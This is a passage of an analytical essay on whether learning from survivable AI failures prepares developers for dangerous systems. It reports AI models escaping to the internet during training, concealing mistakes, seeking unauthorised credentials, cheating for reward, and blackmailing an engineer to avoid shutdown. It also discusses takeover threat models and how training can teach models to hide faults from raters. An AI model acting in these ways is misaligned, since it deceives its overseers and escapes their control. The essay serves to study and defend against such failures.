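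OpenAI's policy was also moving away from learning mainly from release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the delay, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A company that writes a safety case has to explain why a run is safe before it sees how the run goes, although it can use lessons from earlier runs.

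In October OpenAI said it would stop giving its leading models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). In August, staff still had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

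OpenAI did learn, but it took two escapes before the company trained its best models offline. People already knew that an AI would find it harder to escape from a computer without an internet connection. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts said basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress had both contributed. The failures seem to have taught OpenAI more about how urgently it had to act than about what to do. Other companies could use that lesson too, if they act on it before having an escape of their own.

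### What the record leaves out

The successful lessons in this record come from failures that somebody noticed, understood and chose to publish. The problem with the GPT-4o update was so obvious that users spotted it within days. A change that made people slightly more dependent on a chatbot, or slightly worse at judging evidence, might never produce a conversation that anyone would think to post.

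OpenAI found some of its own failures only after the break-in, when it ran improved monitors over old training records. It discovered that one of the models had cheated more and more during training and had sometimes been rewarded for it, which would have encouraged more cheating. Nobody had examined the records closely enough before, and a company that kept no records could not have made this check.

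Other failures stay private for months. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unpublished incidents, the earliest from October 2025. According to Fried and Sabin, models had concealed mistakes, looked for login details they had no right to use, invented earnings figures and put files on the public internet without asking. Anyone who judged OpenAI's models in August from published incidents would not have known about these six. Smaller companies, with fewer reporters watching them, may publish even less.

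A failure can also be recorded as recoverable when the person harmed could not recover from it. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that over months of conversation ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025 the families of four other people who had died by suicide also sued the company.

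OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and it has since introduced parental controls. If the families' allegations are true, the company survived these failures and learned from them, and later users may be safer. That would be a successful correction in OpenAI's terms, but the people who died cannot benefit from it.

Statistics can't easily show how many such deaths there have been, if any. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at roughly the world's average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, that would be about 72,000 deaths a year, even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1 percent increase would mean 720 more deaths, spread over so many countries that they wouldn't be noticeable in national figures. A 1 percent decrease, because ChatGPT had persuaded some people to get help, would be just as hard to see. Researchers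 would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, or study the conversations, most of which only the companies and the users can read.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran on OpenAI's computers. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine what the model does. Anyone can then download, copy and run the model without the developer's knowledge.

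If somebody discovers a dangerous fault after a model's weights are published, the developer can release a corrected version, but it can't make people install it or see what they do with the old one. People can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, often at a small fraction of the original cost. The full GPT-2 release in November 2019 was therefore a different kind of step from putting a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI could turn off only the versions of GPT-2 it had not yet released, so thezvi's praise for testing the model while OpenAI could still turn it off applies only to those versions.

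Suppose the harm a fault does each day is proportional to how much people use the model. If the developer withdraws a hosted model after four days, the fault does four days' worth of harm. If the weights are public, and use of the faulty version halves every year after those four days, the fault does about 527 more days' worth of harm at the original level of use (365/ln 2). The total is more than 130 times as much harm from the same mistake, discovered just as quickly. These figures are invented, and users might abandon a faulty model much faster, but somebody who wants to exploit the fault will keep a copy.

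Limiting the first release to people the developer trusts doesn't solve the problem either. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

OpenAI resumed publishing model weights in August 2025, after Altman had delayed the release, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This testing fits the request in the 2025 statement that developers consider how a malicious user might modify a model. It also reverses the usual order of iterative deployment, because the developer has to find the serious faults before anyone outside uses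 the model.

Public weights do help safety, because outside researchers can study the model without asking permission and defenders can use it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in, Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct what had happened. A developer can also learn a great deal from publishing weights, but it can apply those lessons only to its next model, since it can't change the copies already in circulation.

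### Assessors and incident reports

If companies publish only some of their failures, letting outsiders look for the rest is one remedy. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

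The investigation of the break-in shows what assessors can add. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and gave the public a much clearer account of the models' motives than OpenAI's first announcement had. But OpenAI had invited them and limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The first warning signs dated from May, so the limits kept them from examining why staff had failed to act. According to Forlini, OpenAI's own report also left out the instructions it had given the models.

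American air accident investigators can investigate without an airline's invitation, whereas the assessors depend on agreements with the companies they examine. They can look into only what the agreements cover, and a company that dislikes their findings might not renew. They also have access to only a few companies. Even so, a company will find it much harder to forget an incident once an outsider has read the transcripts.

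Incident reporting could cover more companies at a lower cost. Under the procedure that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, any employee can flag a possible incident. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases, particularly those involving other companies, go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. The break-in at Hugging Face would presumably have gone on that track, so the deadlines are least likely to apply to the incidents people most need to hear about. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, but senior leadership may have been behind that decision.

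The law fills only part of the gap. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework on how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a company might not have to report a model that lies about its work or breaks into a server without hurting anyone. The state also keeps individual reports confidential. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news stories, so they tend to miss incidents that journalists don't hear about.

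Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Say that a company's monitors find 40 failures in a month of use, that assessors searching independently find 30, and that 12 failures are on both lists. The assessors found 12 of the monitors' 40, or 30 percent. If they also found about 30 percent of all failures, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different failures, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

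The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. But both groups will tend to catch the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. Assessors who search only the transcripts the company's monitors have flagged will find almost nothing new, and the company will seem to have found nearly everything. Assessors would have to choose their own sample of the models' work to make the estimate useful, including work that nobody had reason to suspect.

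## Whether survivable AI failures prepare for dangerous ones

A company could find and fix every failure in its current AI models and still be badly wrong about the next ones. Iterative deployment prepares people for dangerous systems only if the lessons of survivable failures still hold when a failure could be fatal. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have argued for years about whether those lessons will hold. Much of the argument concerns the "first critical try", the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

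### Why safe experiments differ from the dangerous case

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that humanity will get only one attempt at artificial superintelligence (ASI). Developers can practise on weaker AI, but only in experiments that everybody would survive if they went wrong. Every such experiment therefore differs from the dangerous case in at least one important way, because the AI can't defeat humanity. A system that reasons well would know this, and might behave well only while it remained true.

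He compares this to deciding whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. An honest person would repay the loan, but so would a patient thief. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't help, because the thief would repay it every time.

The value of a safe test depends on how likely it is to reveal a dangerous fault. Suppose that a new system has a 50 percent chance of a fault that would be fatal once the system was powerful enough. Write *t* for the chance that safe tests would reveal such a fault, and assume that they never raise false alarms. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the system has the fault anyway is

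0.5(1 − *t*) / [0.5(1 − *t*) + 0.5] = (1 − *t*)/(2 − *t*)

| Chance that safe tests would reveal a fatal fault (*t*) | Chance of a fatal fault after clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Further tests lower the risk only if they can reveal faults that earlier ones would have missed. A clean record also has statistical limits, which would apply even if every test perfectly resembled real use.

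### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant leaked past valves during the long flight and reacted in the pipes as the spacecraft prepared to fire its engine. Yudkowsky points out that NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew all the relevant physics. But no ground test had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

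The example strongly supports his point about safe tests. NASA had based much of the design on satellites that orbit the Earth, and its investigators concluded that the project had relied too heavily on those satellites' record. But it is a poor example of a critical try, because NASA could learn from the loss and build another spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments, reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years.

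The Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that France began building around 1929, was closer to a critical try. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected the terrain to delay an attack until reinforcements arrived. German tanks came through the forest in May 1940, and France surrendered about six weeks later, with no chance to build a better line and try again.

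Commenters on the essay object that the forts did roughly what their planners wanted, pushing any German attack north into Belgium, where the French army meant to meet it. Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because the wider plan failed and France had only one attempt at it. A bigger problem for him is that a safe test had given the right answer. In 1938 the French general Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which German forces took 60 hours to get through the Ardennes to the river Meuse, and his superiors thought him too pessimistic. In 1940 the Germans took about 57 hours. Yudkowsky mentions that France ignored some war games, but this is evidence that institutions fail to use the lessons of safe experiments, rather than that safe experiments can't teach them.

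Germany's invasion was a gamble too, and it worked, so having only one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky also chose examples of failure. His third is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. In 1982 NASA sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so NASA could send no further corrections. The example illustrates well how an error can destroy the means of correcting it. But Viking 1 was also America's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for more than six years, though NASA had designed it to last 90 days.

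A list of failed first attempts can't show how often first attempts fail, just as a list of successful booms can't show how often booms succeed. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay gave figures that come closer to a failure rate. Up to about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (small, cheap satellites) never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The share later fell to about 20 percent, partly because builders could buy components that had already flown. A 50 percent failure rate would be terrible for a critical try, but the improvement shows that experience can carry over from one spacecraft to another.

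### Does there have to be a critical try?

A critical try, where a mistake would leave no chance to learn, need not be frightening. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try if somebody might have poisoned it, even though the water is almost certainly safe.

People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon. Carlsmith argues that they do it by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 astronauts flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. The rehearsal was useful because the Moon's gravity is the same whether or not astronauts intend to land. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from the belief that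 no similar rehearsal is possible. That belief needs its own defence, because the existence of a critical try doesn't imply that rehearsal is impossible.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished critical tries from deadlines, using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If engineers have time to launch a second mission after the first fails, they face a deadline. But if they build a shield close to Earth, they face a critical try, because they can't find out whether the shield works until the asteroid hits it, and by then it is too late to build another.

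Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when AI systems could first take over the world if they tried. Before then, people are safe because the systems can't take over, but afterwards their safety depends on the systems choosing not to. He distinguishes four versions of this situation.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How hard the situation is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, alone | That AI tries | Possible to avoid if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
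| Several AIs, together | All of them try and coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs, separately, within a short time | All of them seek power at about the same time | Hardest, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
| Several AIs, separately, over a long time | All of them seek power and people fail to correct it | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with each attempt |

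Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself, and later another escapes independently in a different country. People may have dealt with the first if the second escapes six months later, but they may have to fight both at once if the escapes are only days apart. A war, or seeing one AI try to seize power, could prompt many systems to seek power at the same time.

Carlsmith argues that besides predicting how a dangerous system will behave, developers can try to prevent any system from becoming powerful enough to take over, so that people can survive a failed attempt and learn from it. But he thinks that if companies keep building and releasing more capable AI, some group of systems will probably be able to take over together eventually. People might not know when this had become possible, and more critical tries could follow.

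### What earlier trials can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot beforehand, because researchers can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and study how AI systems come to deceive people. He also sees no reason for a great leap between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, since companies can keep training their models as capability gradually rises. And he expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

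Christiano's main concession is that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Engineers usually have to fix a design because it visibly doesn't work, but in this case nothing would force companies to solve alignment until it was too late. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. The French high command was in a similar position in 1938, when it had the result of Prételat's exercise but no defeat had forced it to act.

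In a comment on the 2026 essay, Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. This work includes alignment research, making society harder to attack, and getting weaker AIs to do useful safety research. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks says that Yudkowsky often points out ways this preparation could fail but rarely addresses the best reasons to expect it to work. One such reason, which Marks gave in 2022, is that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well.

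Yudkowsky replies in the essay that he never said people could learn nothing from experiments, or that anyone could prove an AI safe by mathematics alone. One commenter defended him with an analogy, saying that if Alice asks whether enough paintings will sell to pay the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. Another commenter said that the real disagreement is about how much learning transfers from safe systems to dangerous ones, and that the essay contains no argument that could settle the question.

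Both commenters are right. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Marks all accept that there will be at least one critical try and that earlier experiments teach something. They also agree that current methods aren't good enough. They disagree about the size of *t* in the calculation above, and historical analogies can't supply that number for AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, suggested in another comment that being "first" is a matter of degree. Launching a capsule identical to ten that have already reached the space station is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts on board. Developers can make an AI system's critical try less of a first by running very realistic tests, and less critical by adding monitoring and backups. But he expects several critical tries. If there were two, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failing, people would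 have a 44 percent chance of getting through both.

Kokotajlo is more worried about haste than about any technical obstacle. In several exercises his group ran, the AIs told company bosses that they couldn't reliably align the next model and needed more time. The bosses told them to carry on because competitors were catching up. These exercises are weak evidence of what real executives would do, but they illustrate how a company can carry on even after learning from its experiments that it should stop, a danger Christiano also recognises.

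### Problems that nobody sees

Iteration can fail even if AI improves gradually and companies are patient. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes several ways this can happen without a sudden leap in capability. People have to see a problem before they can fix it, so a method that hides problems can do more harm than one that leaves them alone.

If a software company pays its programmers a bonus whenever fewer error messages reach the manager's screen, they can earn it by fixing faults or by making the program fail silently, and the manager can't tell which they did. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same flaw, because it rewards an answer whose faults the raters miss as much as one without faults.

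He concludes that alignment researchers should focus on cases where iteration fails, because companies will fix visible problems anyway. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, objected that iteration can partly succeed. A method can solve some problems while hiding others, and the problems it solves may determine whether the outcome is good.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80. Training fixes 60 and teaches the model to conceal the other 20. The model is now much better, with 40 faults instead of 100, which is Ngo's point. But the raters now see no faults, so they have no reason to keep looking for the remaining 40, which is Wentworth's point. Whether the training was worthwhile depends on how dangerous those 40 are and whether anybody has another way to find them.

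People can also miss a problem because they don't know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works and spreads around the world before anybody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing whether the generator produced electricity would not have led anybody to ask. Wentworth also mentions leaded petrol, which passed its early tests for a similar reason.

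An AI might suggest the missing question, but people would still have to judge its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching somebody make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says it lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, and doing an experiment to find out would risk an explosion.

### The doomed rock climber

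If developers fix only the failures they can see, their first disaster may come later, from a more powerful system. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this possibility to argue that safety work can itself be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher. Refusing would be kinder, because she would then break a few bones instead of dying.

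The version for AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work means that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a hard-to-believe conclusion. The reasoning doesn't apply to every precaution, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous one.

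An optimist could reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or equipment. They also think near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than harm, because safeguards require a precision that causing damage doesn't. Using AI to protect people from AI might keep safety and danger in balance on average, but even a brief imbalance could be disastrous if the systems were powerful enough.

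Someone could also reject the second premise, because people can prepare to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is sometimes worthwhile. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. But they doubt such measures would be enough against a very powerful AI, and warn that delaying a failure could make it worse.

A third objection is that people learn from failures, so looking only at the first one is a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit they have no decisive reply to the view that one large failure would permanently end dangerous AI development, while a small one would not.

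Their doubts about learning also weaken their own argument, because an early failure is worth having only if it makes a later one less likely. Suppose that without safety work an early failure will kill 10,000 people, and that a later failure will kill a million either way. Safety work that prevents the early failure then saves 10,000 lives, even though the first failure to happen is now the one that kills a million. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which police can save a village from a terrorist but not the town he attacks next, and agree that the police should save the village.

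In this example, letting the early failure happen would save lives on average if it cut the chance of the later one by just over one percentage point. But safety work may cut that chance too, so the early failure has to cut it by over a percentage point more than safety work does. The climber's first fall ends her climb, but an early failure is less likely to stop the AI industry, since OpenAI's pauses after its models escaped lasted only weeks. Researchers can also learn from failures in tests, which kill nobody.

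The argument is most convincing against safety work that removes the warning signs and leaves the danger. Developers who train a model to pass a particular test may be delaying its failure until it can do more harm.

### What carries over in experiments

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional workplaces. Some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often, when tempted, it blackmailed somebody, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

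| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| More of these examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of transfer. In the training conversations, a user had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude had the dilemma and could act. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

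The quality of the advice mattered as well as its subject. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose from 1 percent to 19 percent. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

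Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, shows how misleading a good test result can be. Anthropic trained it on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed the difference, like the manager in Wentworth's software company.

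These results support Christiano's and Marks's views, though Marks co-wrote the study. Anthropic noticed a survivable failure, worked out a likely cause and found training that helped even in situations it didn't cover. But the experiments measured transfer from one safe setting to another, and none of the models was capable of a takeover. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods will work on more capable models, and don't fully understand why some of the methods work now.

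OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models, partway through their development, on extra documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to the ones they described. In ordinary chat tests, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI produced similar improvements. When the models worked as agents, neither kind made any noticeable difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so one result doesn't refute the other, but the approach clearly doesn't always work as well as it did for Anthropic.

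A model's earlier training can also change what it learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. A developer who checked only the alignment training could miss the difference.

Fixing one failure also leaves others to find. A year after the blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting with fraud.

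Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on most of Anthropic's tests, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### What would raise or lower confidence in transfer

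Nobody can directly observe whether lessons transfer to a critical try until it happens. But researchers can check how well lessons transfer between less dangerous systems, and whether they transfer less well as the systems become more capable.

| What to check | More confidence if | Less confidence if |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about the next model, written down before its training | They keep coming true in unfamiliar situations | Errors grow as the jump in capability grows |
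| New kinds of misbehaviour | Weaker models show clumsy versions first | They first appear in a model that is already good at them |
| Separate audits after a fix | They improve as much as the test that prompted the fix | Only that test improves |
| Behaviour in real use | It matches behaviour in tests | Models behave worse when they don't suspect a test |
| Explanations of why a method works | They correctly predict when it will fail | Researchers find out only by trying it |
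| Companies' response to bad results | They delay or cancel a model | They retrain it until it passes and then release it |

Researchers can also estimate *t* by planting faults. One team trains dangerous habits into 20 models, and a second team looks for them using only safe tests, without knowing what the habits are. If the second team finds 18, the estimate is 90 percent, and the risk left after clean tests in the earlier example would be 9 percent. If the teams repeat the exercise on more capable models and the second team finds only 10, the estimate drops to 50 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. These estimates could be too optimistic, because the first team can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.
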